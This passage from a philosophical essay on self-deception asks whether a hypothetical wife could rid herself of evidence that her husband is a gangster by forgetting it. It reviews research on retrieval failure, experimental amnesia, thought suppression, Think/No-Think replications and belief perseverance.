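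On this theory, Smith may not have forgotten the shortcut. If he would have recalled it as soon as anyone asked, it was accessible, so he forgot it only if he intended to recall it. Perhaps a general intention to take the quickest route is enough, but that isn't obvious.

Gloria is even further from meeting the condition, because she intends *not* to recall C−. Frise's theory therefore implies that she forgets C− only if it becomes inaccessible to her. On that theory, if C− fails to come to mind merely because she never tries to recall it, she hasn't forgotten it, and Lynch would be wrong to say that whatever fails to come to mind when relevant has been forgotten. But Gloria's problem is much the same whether or not this counts as forgetting. She still needs C− to stay out of mind whenever she seriously asks herself what Tony is like, and she can't rely on that while the memory is easy to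 recall.

Psychologists are no more united. In Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2007), in *Forgetting*, four researchers write separately about the concept, and three of them define it differently. David Rubin equates forgetting with failed retrieval, even if another attempt would succeed. Michael Davis recognises a "strong form" of forgetting, which is total erasure, and prefers to call everything else retrieval failure. John Wixted thinks that both of them miss what psychologists have traditionally studied. On his definition, a person has forgotten an item if a cue that once brought it back is now less likely to do so:

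P(recall at the earlier time, given cue q) > P(recall at the later time, given cue q)

In Wixted's example of forgetting, the word "Maria" brings "Cocina" to mind the day after dinner at a restaurant called Maria's Cocina, but no longer does a month later. If a different, weaker cue failed, he would call that only a retrieval failure. On this view, if Smith learned of the shortcut from a map and had never thought of it while standing at A, then standing at A was never an effective cue, and its failure to bring the shortcut to mind now does not show that he has forgotten anything.

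Della Sala and Cubelli (2021), in *Forgetting*, define forgetting for neuropsychologists to include partial and total losses, whether temporary or permanent. Most of these writers therefore count a temporary lapse as forgetting. Wixted counts it only if the same cue used to retrieve the memory, and it is never forgetting in Davis's strong sense.

Wixted's definition is the best one for measuring how memory changes over time, because it holds the cue constant. It is less useful for Gloria, whose cues will vary. She needs to know whether anything she is likely to encounter will remind her of the headline, so it is better to ask whether C− is still in her memory and how hard it is to retrieve.

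### Telling a blocked memory from a missing one

Until the 1960s, according to Bjork, Bjork and Caughey (2007), researchers typically asked people to recall everything they could from a list and assumed that this reflected what they had stored. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, showed that this assumption was wrong. Participants saw lists of 12, 24 or 48 words once, with one, two or four words in each named category. Some participants then tried to recall the words with the category names in front of them, and others without.

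Those who had the names recalled more. The advantage was greater for longer lists and smaller when each category contained more words. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words that people failed to recall without help were still sufficiently intact in memory. These words were *available*, in their terms, but not *accessible*. (Michaelian takes his distinction from them.)

The most direct way to test whether a memory survives is to give the person a better cue. If they then remember, the memory was not erased, provided that the cue did not give the answer away. A participant who reads the name of a category can guess some of its most common members without remembering them. Similarly, if a detective asked Gloria whether she had read that Tony's uncle was linked to organised crime, she might think of the Mob only because he had just told her. It would be better to ask her what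 was in the paper that week. Researchers also vary the cue to find out whether a failure to remember is specific to one cue, as in some of the Think/No-Think experiments on deliberately avoided memories.

Recognition is usually easier than recall, since the person only has to pick out the right answer. Michaelian cites a finding by Bjork and Vanderhuele that people recognise "forgotten" items far more often than by chance. That is good evidence that some memory of the items remains, though perhaps not much. Someone might choose the right headline from a list of five because it looks familiar, without remembering where she saw it or what she concluded from it.

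People can fail to recognise something that is still in their memory. In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, Muter (1978) asked 54 people to pick out famous surnames and then gave them cues for recalling the same names. They had failed to recognise 53.4 per cent of the names they later recalled. A surname alone may not bring anyone in particular to mind, whereas a suitable cue leads to the right person.

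Recognition tests also have to allow for false information. Suppose a witness is shown a stop sign and later reads that it was a yield sign. If she then chooses "yield", she may have lost the original memory or be unable to retrieve it. She may also remember both and trust what she read, or she may never have noticed the stop sign. Elizabeth Loftus explains in her contribution to Davis and colleagues that some experimenters removed the false answer and asked people to choose between a stop sign and a no-parking sign. In some of these studies, misled people did as well as anyone else, which suggests that their memory was undamaged. In others they did worse. Gloria might need a similar test if Tony had told her that the article was about someone else's uncle.

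Giving people more time is simpler. If the answer eventually comes, they had it all along, as the witness did while making dinner. But we don't learn why it came then. The witness may have needed time, or may have been reminded by seeing a tomato. Repeated attempts can tell us more than a single long one. *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* reports a proposal by the neuropsychologists Warrington and Shallice, who studied patients with damaged knowledge of facts and meanings. They proposed that a patient who can produce an item on some days but not others probably has trouble reaching it, while one who fails every time is more likely to have lost the knowledge itself. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a patient whose access to a memory was blocked thoroughly enough would also fail every time.

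Researchers can test whether people are trying to remember by paying them for accurate recall, as the economist Florian Zimmermann did with unwelcome test results. If payment improves recall, the information was not erased. It might have been hard to retrieve, or the person might have preferred not to retrieve it, or might have remembered it and preferred not to report it. Only some of these involve a failure of memory. If payment makes no difference, this could be because effort doesn't help, as when someone tries hard to recall a name and can't.

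Relearning is probably the most sensitive test. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured memory by how much effort he saved when he relearned old material. People can relearn material faster than they first learned it even when they can't recall it, which suggests that a trace has survived. Researchers have found such savings in very simple animals too. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* infers a surviving trace from molecular data on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which had lost a learned sensitivity. But savings don't show that a person could ever bring the original memory to mind, and a trace that only speeds up relearning would not affect Gloria until she started to learn about the Mob again.

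If someone fails all five tests, erasure looks likely, and at some point it becomes unreasonable to expect anything else. But the failures don't prove erasure, because an untried cue might still work. Rubin adds that the cue may no longer exist. If only the sight of a certain building could have brought back a memory, and the building has since been demolished, no test will reveal the memory.

Davis thinks that to prove a memory is gone, researchers would need to show that every cellular and molecular change in the nervous system involved in forming it had reversed, which he considers impossible at present. The case he offers that comes closest to an exception is his mother's. Even when she no longer seemed to know who he was, she could still tell him confidently that her own mother was born in Dearborn, Michigan. By the age of 90 she could no longer tell him this, and a scan showed that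 the cells of her cortex were gone.

### The dispute over amnesia

Neuroscientists face the same uncertainty when they cause amnesia in animals. In a typical experiment, a rat learns something, and the experimenter then gives it a drug that interferes with the chemistry of memory, often by stopping cells from making new proteins. The rat performs well soon afterwards but badly the next day. The drug may have prevented a lasting memory from forming, or the memory may have formed but the rat can't retrieve it.

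In *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia* (2006), Miller and Matzel wrote that researchers had argued for at least forty years about whether amnesia is a loss of memory or a failure to retrieve it, partly because definitions were unclear and partly because their theories differed. Miller and Matzel thought that the connections between nerve cells that hold a memory stabilise within milliseconds, so much of the damage would come too late to prevent storage. They concluded that amnesia is at least partly a failure of retrieval.

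The main evidence that amnesia is a retrieval failure is that the missing memories often come back. In an experiment described in *The computational nature of memory modification*, rats that received a protein-blocking drug after recalling a learned fear showed less fear the next day, but the fear had returned in a test after six days. Reminders can also reverse amnesia. *Rehebbilitating Memory* reports that another dose of the drug that caused the amnesia can reverse it too, and proposes that the drugged state became part of what the animal learned, so being drugged again works as a cue.

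Defenders of the storage view can reasonably reply that the drug may have weakened the memory without quite destroying it. A reminder, or even the test itself, might then teach the animal a little more, and this partial relearning, added to what was left of the memory, could be enough to restore its behaviour. When Karim Nader introduced a 2006 collection of papers on the dispute, *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia*, he complained that researchers too readily treated a recovery of performance as a recovery of memory.

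Experimenters can check whether a reminder helps an animal retrieve a memory or just teaches it again. In *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, rats learned where to find an escape platform in a pool, then some received partial damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. These rats appeared to have forgotten the location, but they remembered it after a reminder. The same reminder procedure did not teach them a new location in an unfamiliar setting, so it had probably helped them retrieve something they already knew.

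A later method uses no reminders. Researchers can genetically label the cells that are active while an animal learns, so that light can reactivate them later. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) used this method to study infantile amnesia, the ordinary forgetting of early life, which occurs without drugs or injury. The researchers gave 17-day-old mice foot shocks in a particular chamber and labelled the cells active at the time in part of the hippocampus. Mice that learn a fear this young normally lose it as they grow up.

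At 63 days, the researchers put the mice in a different chamber and turned a blue light on and off in three-minute periods. The mice behaved much like mice that had never received shocks when the light was off, but froze significantly more, a sign of fear, when it was on. Mice that had visited the first chamber without being shocked had just as many labelled cells, but the light did not make them freeze.

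This is hard to explain if the early memory had disappeared. The comparison with the unshocked mice also makes it unlikely that the mice froze merely because the light was unpleasant. However, *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* points out that such stimulation also alters the activity of other cells in the region, so the labelled cells may not account for the whole effect. We also can't tell whether the mice, which froze in a chamber where nothing had ever happened to them, recalled the shocks or only felt afraid. Most importantly for Gloria, no natural cue works like a light shining into the brain. A memory that only such a light could reach would be available in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense, but it would be no more use to her than one that had disappeared.

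*Rethinking Memory Impairments*, a 2026 review that Miller wrote with three colleagues, goes further than he did twenty years earlier. It concludes that the right cues can restore most, if not all, of the memories impaired by treatments that induce amnesia. On this account, the treatments cause new learning that interferes with the old. The evidence for recovery is now strong enough that a day of poor performance should not persuade anyone that a memory has been destroyed. But the review is mainly about deliberately induced amnesia, and ordinary forgetting may often be different. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, a study of people, attributes ordinary forgetting to the decay of stored memories, though its evidence, differences in how people's brain regions are connected, is fairly indirect.

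The dispute is also hard to settle. When Nader invited researchers to contribute to his collection, he asked supporters of retrieval failure whether anything could refute their view, and supporters of storage failure whether anyone could prove that a memory was absent. Both questions are still hard to answer, because a better reminder might work where one has failed, and when a reminder succeeds, the animal may have learned from it rather than retrieved the old memory.

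### What Gloria would believe

In the stronger version of Gloria's story, the headline and the odd incidents convince her that Tony is a gangster. She then spends the evening watching a film. If C− is merely not in mind during the film, she doesn't come to believe p. She has kept her old belief throughout, and she will find this out as soon as a friend asks how Tony is.

With retrieval failure, she could come to believe p. When she asks herself what sort of man she married, his generosity comes to mind but the headline doesn't, and she concludes that he is a good man. If this happens regularly, she passes Lynch's test for believing it. How long the belief lasts depends on what reminders she meets. The uncle may come to lunch, or Tony may take a call at two in the morning and go out without explaining. A lawyer may question her under oath about what she knew and when, which would give her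 both a good cue and a strong incentive to remember.

There may also be a long period in which some cues bring the evidence to mind and others don't. At a birthday party, she thinks Tony is a decent man, and at lunch with his uncle, she thinks he is a criminal. It would be misleading to say that she believed p throughout that period, or that she disbelieved it. What she believes depends on whom she is with, which makes this a rather unreliable way to deceive oneself.

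Only erasure could give her lasting relief without further effort, and only if it removed her conviction that Tony is a gangster along with the evidence for it. People often keep a conviction after losing their reasons for it. If both disappeared, no cue could restore them, and she would believe p until she learned something new.

She might soon reach the conclusion again. If she had lost only the headline and the insight it prompted, she would still remember every incident, and one more newspaper would be enough to prompt the insight again. If she reached the conclusion faster the second time, a trace of the first occasion might have survived, but she might also have been faster because she had been married to Tony for longer by then.

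## Experiments on whether avoiding a thought makes people forget it

Gloria's strategy can work only if turning her mind away from C− at least makes it hard to retrieve. Psychologists have studied whether this happens using two kinds of experiment. In thought-suppression experiments, people try not to think of something for minutes or days, and researchers usually count how often they think of it anyway. In Think/No-Think experiments, people see a reminder of something they have learned, try to stop the memory from coming to mind, and later try to recall it.

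Lynch appeals to both kinds of experiment and concludes that there is little reason to think people can deceive themselves in the way attentionalists describe. Much of the Think/No-Think research is newer than his paper. It requires some changes to his argument but gives attentionalists only limited support.

### Trying not to think about bears

In a 1987 experiment described in the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked people to say aloud whatever came into their heads and to ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Some participants first tried not to think of white bears and then tried to think of them, while others did the two tasks in the opposite order. People who suppressed the thought first later had it more often than people who were free to think it from the start. Psychologists call this the rebound effect.

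Wegner's explanation was that distractions turn into reminders. Someone trying not to think of a white bear looks around the room and thinks about the computer instead. The computer becomes associated with the bear and later brings it back to mind. Gloria dwells on Tony's good qualities whenever she wants to stop thinking about the Mob. If Wegner is right, Tony's generosity might start to remind her of the Mob.

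Thinking about a white bear is not very upsetting, and Lynch puts more weight on three studies of distressing thoughts. In a 1994 study by Trinder and Salkovskis, people chose a negative intrusive thought, dwelt on it for a few minutes, and then recorded for four days whenever it came to mind. Those who tried to suppress it recorded over twice as many intrusions as those who only took note of it. In 2006, Geraerts and colleagues had people think for two minutes about the most distressing event of their last two years and then suppress the thought for another two minutes. The people who suppressed it best had the most intrusions over the following week. The 2006 study is weaker evidence that suppression causes intrusions, because people who can easily suppress a bad memory may differ in other ways from people who can't.

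Counting intrusions is also a limited way to measure forgetting. Frequent intrusions show that suppression has failed, but a week without any wouldn't show that Gloria had forgotten anything, since it may be only non-access.

Only the third study tested memory directly. In 1997, Rassin, Merckelbach and Muris showed people a disturbing film clip of a bear attacking a man, sent them home, and had them return five hours later. They told half of them to suppress thoughts of the clip in the meantime. That half remembered its details no worse than the others did, and had thought about it more. This is close to what happens to Gloria on her first evening. But this was one experiment with one film, and it could easily have missed a small effect.

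Lynch describes the rebound effect as quite robust, which was a fair reading of the evidence when he wrote. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, a meta-analysis from 2001, had found a small to moderate rebound, whose size depended on the thought and on how researchers measured its frequency. In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, which appears to be the latest meta-analysis of the effect, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) combined 41 comparisons and found an average rebound of d = 0.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.35. (d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small.) After correcting for the tendency of small studies to be published only when their results are striking, they could no longer distinguish the rebound from zero. They add that the correction is imprecise when results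 vary as much as these do.

The figure is also of limited use for Gloria's case because Wang and colleagues included only experiments whose comparison group deliberately concentrated on the thought. People who have just spent several minutes concentrating on white bears may have run out of things to think about them, which would make the suppression group seem to rebound. Gloria's alternative to suppression is to let thoughts of the Mob come and go, without concentrating on them.

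The same meta-analysis also covers what happens during suppression. Unsurprisingly, when people had nothing else to do, those suppressing a thought had it much less often than those concentrating on it (d = −1.38). But when people also had to do something demanding, such as memorising a string of digits, those suppressing the thought had it more often than those trying to think it (d = 0.34). Wegner counted stress as a demand of this kind. In a 2005 review that Lynch quotes, Rassin wrote that suppression is "ineffective in the short run". That looks too strong for calm people with nothing else to do, but Gloria is probably under stress, because she has just read that her husband's family may be gangsters.

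### Blocking a memory when a reminder appears

Anderson and Green (2001) introduced the Think/No-Think task in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*. In this task, people have to stop a thought from coming to mind for only a few seconds each time they see a reminder, rather than keep it away for minutes as in the white-bear experiments.

Versions vary, but the one that Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023) used in *Suppression-induced forgetting* is fairly typical. It has three main phases:

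1. **Learning.** Participants study 54 pairs of words, such as "waffle" and "maple", and take repeated tests until they have produced the second word of every pair.
2. **Think/No-Think.** The first words of some pairs appear on a screen one at a time. If the word is green, the participant says its partner aloud. If it is red, she keeps looking at the word but stops its partner from coming to mind. She does this twelve times for each of twelve red words and twelve green ones. Another twelve pairs, the baseline, do not appear in this phase at all.
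3. **Final test.** Participants try to recall the partners of all the words, whatever colour they were before.

The test for forgetting compares red words with baseline words. If people recall fewer partners of the red words than of the baseline words, blocking a memory has harmed it more than leaving it alone, an effect called suppression-induced forgetting. A gap between red and green words would show only that practice helps, because people have practised the green ones and so remember them best.

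Some participants don't follow the instructions. A person who expects a test may block "maple" while the red word is on the screen and then check that she still remembers it. Wiechert and colleagues therefore asked participants afterwards whether they had done this kind of thing, and excluded the 15 who admitted to it most.

Anderson and Green found suppression-induced forgetting in several experiments, and it increased with the number of times people had blocked a memory, up to sixteen. They also reported that the forgetting persisted when people were offered rewards for accurate recall. This makes it less likely that participants remembered the words but withheld them to please the experimenters, though it doesn't show that the memories were gone.

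### Why it helps to change the cue

*A multiverse analysis of early attempts to replicate memory suppression* (Wessel, Albers and colleagues, 2020) gives several possible explanations for why a participant might have trouble recalling "maple" when she sees "waffle" at the end of the experiment. She may have kept "maple" out of mind by thinking of "breakfast", which now interferes with recalling "maple". The link between "waffle" and "maple" may have weakened. Or the memory of "maple" itself may have become less active, which psychologists call inhibition.

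To separate these possibilities, Anderson and Green added a test with a new cue. Participants see a word related in meaning to the missing one, along with the missing word's first letter, such as "tree" and "m" for "maple". They have never practised blocking anything in response to "tree", so neither the interfering thought nor the weakened link should matter much. If they still have trouble producing "maple", the memory itself seems to be impaired. Anderson and Green found about as much forgetting with new cues as with old ones, and concluded that people had suppressed the memory itself and not just their access to it from the original cue. Some researchers dispute this inference, but whatever the mechanism, the test shows whether the forgetting extends to new cues.

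It is especially useful for thinking about Gloria. She may practise turning her thoughts elsewhere whenever she sees a newspaper, but she will also meet other reminders of the headline, such as lunch with Tony's uncle or the phone ringing at two in the morning. Suppression will help her very little if it only works for newspapers.

How Gloria avoids a memory may also affect how much of it she forgets. Some experimenters tell people to block the memory without putting anything in its place, which is called direct suppression or thought avoidance. Others tell them to think of something else, which is called thought substitution. Gloria is substituting when she reminds herself of Tony's better qualities. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), the largest meta-analysis of the task, found that substitution produced more forgetting than other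 instructions when the test used the old cue, but less when it used a new one. So Gloria's method seems to work better against reminders she has already practised with than against new ones.

### A small effect that often fails to appear

In *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm* (2006), Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues reported three experiments designed to replicate Anderson and Green's result. Blocking words did not make participants forget them. Participants did remember the practised words better than the baseline words, so the task had some effect on memory.

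Other failures took years to be published. Ineke Wessel tried to replicate the effect in 2001 and 2002, using the original instructions translated into Dutch, and again in 2007 with an improved version of the task. Wessel and colleagues published these results in 2020, together with new analyses of two previously published studies. Analysing such data involves many small decisions, such as how to treat extreme scores, so the group tried every combination they considered reasonable. With the old cue, two of the four samples showed significant forgetting in every analysis, one in some analyses, and one in only a single analysis. With new cues, most of the analyses in all the samples showed no significant forgetting.

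The delay is a reason to wonder what other results had gone unpublished. In 2012, Anderson and Huddleston combined 32 published articles with all the data from Anderson's own laboratory, and put the average forgetting at 8 percentage points with the old cue and 6 with a new one. Such averages will be too high if researchers mostly publish their successes. A 2021 meta-analysis by Stramaccia and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.28 in healthy people tested with old cues. An earlier version estimated that about six results were missing from a set of 27 for healthy participants.

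Wiechert and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by registering their methods and analyses in advance. They tested 150 people over video calls, with an experimenter present throughout. With the original cues, participants recalled 78.6 per cent of the words they had blocked and 79.1 per cent of the baseline words (d = 0.03). With new cues, the figures were 72.8 and 73.9 per cent (d = 0.06). The data were about eight times as likely if there was no effect than if there was one for the original cues, and about six times as likely for the new cues. Restricting the analysis to the 63 people who reported following the instructions perfectly made little difference.

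The earlier failure to find forgetting may have been due to testing people at home. Herholz (2024) reports in a master's thesis, *Replicating the Suppression-Induced Forgetting Effect in Online and In-Person Settings*, that Wessel's group repeated the experiment in person with psychology students and did find forgetting. Herholz then tested 108 students, half of them online, and found a significant effect only in the laboratory. This suggests that the setting matters, but a significant result in one group of 54 and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ. Neither experiment used new cues.

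In the 2025 meta-analysis, Clark and colleagues combined 500 effects from 120 studies and found a consistent average effect of between d = 0.20 and d = 0.40. Blocking a memory reduced later recall by about 6 percentage points with the old cue and by 5 to 6 points with a new one. It reduced recognition by only 2 to 4 points. The co-authors include Anderson, but also Jonathan Fawcett, who worked on the unsuccessful online replication. Results varied substantially across studies, which helps explain why careful researchers kept getting different results.

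A more recent experiment illustrates how hard the effect is to detect. Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026), in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall*, tested 80 people in person with 30 pairs of German words. Participants recalled 87 per cent of the words they had blocked and 89 per cent of the baseline words. The difference was just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.040), but in a Bayesian analysis the data were slightly more likely if there was no effect. Wolsink and colleagues had also suspected that people might take longer to recall the blocked words they still remembered. They found no reliable evidence of this, although they acknowledge that their study could have missed a small delay.

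A large study in which many laboratories follow the same plan would be useful. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) announced such a replication, with both thought substitution and thought avoidance, and van Schie (2026) presented it in Barcelona in May. The results do not seem to have been published yet.

The meta-analysis still seems the best guide, and it supports a small average effect. The online experiment's failure to find the effect does not clearly contradict it, since the confidence interval for the old-cue test ran from −0.13 to 0.20, and 0.20 is the bottom of Clark and colleagues' range. Publication bias may have inflated the average somewhat. An effect that is real on average can also be of little use to a person who relies on it. With twelve blocked words, a loss of 6 percentage points is less than one word per participant.

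### Five things to forget

To illustrate how much an effect of this size would help Gloria, suppose that someone would ordinarily recall an item of evidence 80 per cent of the time when it was relevant, and that suppression reduces this to 74 per cent. The chance that the item stays out of mind then rises from 20 to 26 per cent.

But C− contains several items. Suppose there are five of them: the headline, the odd hours and three puzzling incidents. Suppose also that any one would be enough to spoil Gloria's good opinion of Tony, and that whether she recalls one is independent of whether she recalls the others. The chance that all five stay out of mind is then:

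- without suppression, 0.20⁵ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent;
- with suppression, 0.26⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent.

Suppression has more than tripled her chance of success, from about one occasion in 3,000 to one in 840, but that is still too low for her to rely on it.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since remembering the headline would probably remind her of the incidents. If the five items always came to mind together or not at all, she would have a 26 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Given the other assumptions, her true chance is presumably between 26 per cent and the figure for independent items. So even in the most favourable case, she would remember the evidence on about three occasions out of four.

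She may not need to forget all five items, since she might trust Tony again after losing only the headline and the insight that the incidents fit together. If those two items are independent, avoiding them raises her chance of forgetting both from 4 per cent to just under 7. But the starting recall rate of 80 per cent is too low for her case. It is roughly how well people remember arbitrary pairs of words they learned within the hour, and a newly married woman who reads that her husband's uncle is linked to organised crime would surely remember it better than that. If she would otherwise recall the headline 99 times in 100, losing 6 points would still leave her recalling it 93 times.

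An attentionalist could reply that Gloria has much longer to practise. Hamlyn suggested that people forget things by *repeatedly* putting them out of mind, and participants in these experiments typically block each memory no more than sixteen times. A few months of marriage could, in principle, provide thousands of repetitions. Clark and colleagues did find more forgetting after more repetitions when the test used the old cue, but nobody knows whether the forgetting keeps growing over thousands of repetitions, and it would be rash to assume that it does. It is also unclear whether the forgetting would last until the uncle comes to lunch, as Gloria needs it to. Wolsink and colleagues, for example, gave their final test after a two-minute rest.

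She can take more comfort from another of Clark and colleagues' findings, that the effect is larger for memories of people's own lives and worries about the future than for words or pictures. Those are much closer to what she wants to forget. But Wiechert and colleagues point out that it is hard to devise a new cue for an autobiographical memory, so it may be difficult to tell whether the forgetting extends beyond the reminders people have practised with. Wessel and colleagues also mention that Amanda Barnier failed in four attempts to find the effect with autobiographical memories, apparently without publishing the results as a separate article.

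### From the laboratory to a marriage

People can make themselves somewhat worse at recalling something by repeatedly refusing to recall it. Lynch reasonably criticised Van Leeuwen for treating Anderson and Green's Think/No-Think experiments as settling the matter, since they were unrepresentative of the research as a whole. But Lynch himself cites only those experiments and the failed replications by Bulevich and colleagues, which gives the impression of a modest finding that later work failed to confirm. That impression no longer reflects the research either.

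His broader conclusion does not depend on denying this. He argues that when a would-be self-deceiver considers whether p is true, her knowledge of C− will be there to influence her. Given an average loss of 6 percentage points, it usually will be. His claim is stronger than that, however, and a person may sometimes fail to recall a piece of evidence because she has suppressed it. But the experiments make it implausible that she could count on this happening every time the question came up.

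Lynch also considers three reasons an attentionalist might give for disregarding laboratory results, and rejects all of them. His answers have aged unevenly.

The attentionalist might object that the experiments are artificial. Participants in thought-suppression studies have to record every occurrence of the thought they are trying to avoid, which must keep reminding them of it. Lynch answers that the comparison groups also had to record the thought, and had it less often. This shows that the recording alone can't explain the difference, but it doesn't follow, as he thinks, that suppression would fail without the recording. The recording could mainly disturb people who are trying to suppress the thought, just as asking two people every minute whether they were asleep would mainly disturb the one who was trying to sleep. The Think/No-Think task partly avoids this problem because it measures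 what people can recall afterwards. But it is artificial in other ways that may well make suppression easier than it is in life. Participants know exactly which memory to block, and they only have to block it for a few seconds before the reminder disappears.

Wolsink and colleagues suggest that they might have found more forgetting if they had added breaks, checked more closely that participants understood the instructions, and asked them how much they had slept. The effect may therefore depend heavily on good conditions. If it requires a well-rested participant and a diagnostic questionnaire, Gloria can't easily reproduce it at home.

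The attentionalist might also say that real self-deceivers are more strongly motivated. Gloria's marriage is at stake, whereas most participants take part for course credit or a few euros. Lynch answers that emotionally significant memories tend to be more vivid and easier to recall, and that, according to research on rebound, people who try harder to suppress a thought generally succeed less. Wolsink and colleagues provide some support for the first claim. Their participants recalled 90 per cent of the negative words they had blocked and 83 per cent of the neutral ones. However, the amount of forgetting relative to baseline did not differ reliably between the two kinds of word, so the negative words were more memorable but not clearly more resistant to suppression.

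The second half of the answer is doubtful. Rebound experiments compare people who suppress a thought with people who don't, so they don't test what happens when someone already suppressing it tries harder. The rebound also now looks smaller and less certain than Lynch supposed. In the Think/No-Think task, more practice at blocking a memory seems to produce more forgetting, at least when people are tested with the original cue. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Lynch's account, though practice isn't the same as effort. The better reason to think Gloria's motivation won't help her suppress the thought is that it comes with distress, and suppression seems to backfire when people are under strain.

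Finally, the attentionalist might say that participants in experiments consciously follow an instruction, while self-deceivers avoid the evidence without realising it, and so more effectively. Lynch replies that an intentionalist cannot say this, because people know what they are doing when they do it intentionally. Anyone who shares Talbott's doubts that intentional action requires this knowledge will not be persuaded. Even if Lynch is right, his reply defends only his case against *intentional* self-deception. None of these experiments tests what happens when attention drifts away from unwelcome evidence without any plan, as Van Leeuwen and Mele think it often does.

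### Is this repression?

Anderson and Green wrote that their findings "may provide a viable model for repression", Freud's process of pushing unwanted memories into the unconscious. Psychologists were then coming out of a bitter argument over whether people could completely forget childhood abuse and recover the memory years later in therapy. Some welcomed the task as a way to study repression in the laboratory, while others doubted that it had much to do with what Freud meant.

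Wessel and colleagues' most specific objection concerns the new cues. If suppression inhibits a memory, people should find it harder to recall with any cue, new or old. The four samples mostly failed to show this, so the group concluded that the results cast doubt on inhibition and on the idea that repression works this way. Clark and colleagues have since found about as much forgetting with new cues as with old ones across the literature as a whole, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2020.

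Their description of repression raises other difficulties that the new average does not remove. Repression was supposed to make traumatic memories unavailable to consciousness while they went on causing symptoms. Someone who blocks the word "maple" knows that she is doing it, and nothing suggests that the word troubles her afterwards. Some scholars have responded by broadening "repression" to include deliberate avoidance. This makes repression easier to study, but evidence for repression in the broader sense is not evidence for the unconscious process.

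The theory was meant to explain how a person could lose all conscious memory of a terrible experience, but these experiments produce much less forgetting. People who have blocked a word a dozen times still recall it on most occasions, and when they fail, they may recall it on a different test. An attentionalist who wants to say that Gloria loses the headline altogether would need something much more like Freud's process than anything observed in Think/No-Think experiments.

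## Whether a belief changes when the evidence behind it is forgotten

Suppose Gloria manages to stop C− from coming to mind, although the experiments suggest she can't rely on doing so. Lynch grants attentionalists that forgetting the evidence could then rid her of the belief that Tony is a gangster. This doesn't undermine his position, since he doubts that she will forget. But it is a large concession, and whether it is correct depends on what Gloria stored in memory when she shut the newspaper.

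Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Suppose that, before she knew anything about Tony, Gloria would have given even odds on his being a decent man. C+ favours p by 3 to 1, meaning that she was three times as likely to come across such evidence if p is true as if it is false. C− counts against p by 12 to 1. If the two sets of evidence bear on p independently, we can multiply:

odds on p = 1/1 × 3/1 × 1/12 = 1/4

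Odds of 1 to 4 amount to a probability of 20 per cent, so Gloria thinks that Tony is probably not a decent man. Now take C− away and let her work out her opinion afresh from what she still remembers:

odds on p = 1/1 × 3/1 = 3/1

If Gloria works out the probability of p again after forgetting the headline, it rises to 75 per cent and she trusts her husband again. But if she stored her conclusion when she reached it, she can retrieve it without the reasons, and p stays at 20 per cent however thoroughly she forgets the headline. Lynch's concession is right only if she recalculates.

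In an intermediate case, she keeps the conclusion, forgets what it was based on, and then spends an evening thinking about how generous Tony is. If she treats his generosity as new evidence, she will multiply the odds by 3 again, raising them from 1/4 to 3/4, a probability of 43 per cent. A second such evening would bring her to 69 per cent. She would be counting the same evidence repeatedly, which is an easy mistake for someone who doesn't remember whether she has already taken it into account.

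The figure of 75 per cent assumes that Gloria takes her memory at face value. *Memory Manipulation* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a person who reasons correctly and allows for some memories being easier to recall than others. If he is prompted to remember arguments against immigration and none come to mind, he infers that he never knew many and becomes more doubtful that immigration is harmful. Similarly, if Gloria searches her memory for reasons to distrust Tony and finds none, she might become *more* than 75 per cent confident in him. If she knows that she pushes such things away, she learns little from finding none. The paper shows that skewed recall doesn't shift such a person's beliefs on average. But that average includes the wives who had nothing to forget, so a wife who has forgotten evidence against her husband can still be more confident in him than she would be if she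 remembered it.

### Beliefs that outlast their grounds

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely keep track of why they believe things. They reach a conclusion, remember it and forget the reasons, which is sensible given how much else they have to remember. Gloria presumably knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia but doesn't remember where she learned it. If she lost each belief when she forgot the evidence for it, she would have very few beliefs.

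This makes it plausible that she could still believe Tony is a gangster after forgetting why. It doesn't quite show that she would, because nothing in her life counts against her belief about Canberra, whereas she encounters C+, which counts against her belief about Tony, every day at breakfast.

Harman discusses a famous set of experiments that comes closer to her situation. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. Regardless of how participants did, the psychologists told some that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. Then they explained that they had made up the scores. Participants given the high score still rated their own ability higher than those given the low score rated theirs. When the experimenters also warned people that such impressions tend to linger, the effect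 largely went away among those who had taken the test.

These participants remembered the score and knew it was worthless, which should have given them more reason to change their minds than forgetting it would have. So one might expect a belief that survives when its evidence is discredited to survive easily when that evidence is forgotten.

That inference is reasonable but could be wrong. On the usual explanation, participants who thought they had done well found reasons why they should be good at the task (a sensitive temperament, perhaps, or a friend who had been depressed), and these reasons still supported their belief after the score was gone. Gloria might do the same. Once she had decided that Tony is in the Mob, she would see why his uncle always pays in cash, why the friends all over town are so respectful, and why nobody ever visits the warehouse. She could then forget the headline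 and still have these reasons for her belief. But if she shut the newspaper and turned on the television before thinking any of this through, she would not have found the extra reasons. The attentionalist can cite this in favour of looking away early.

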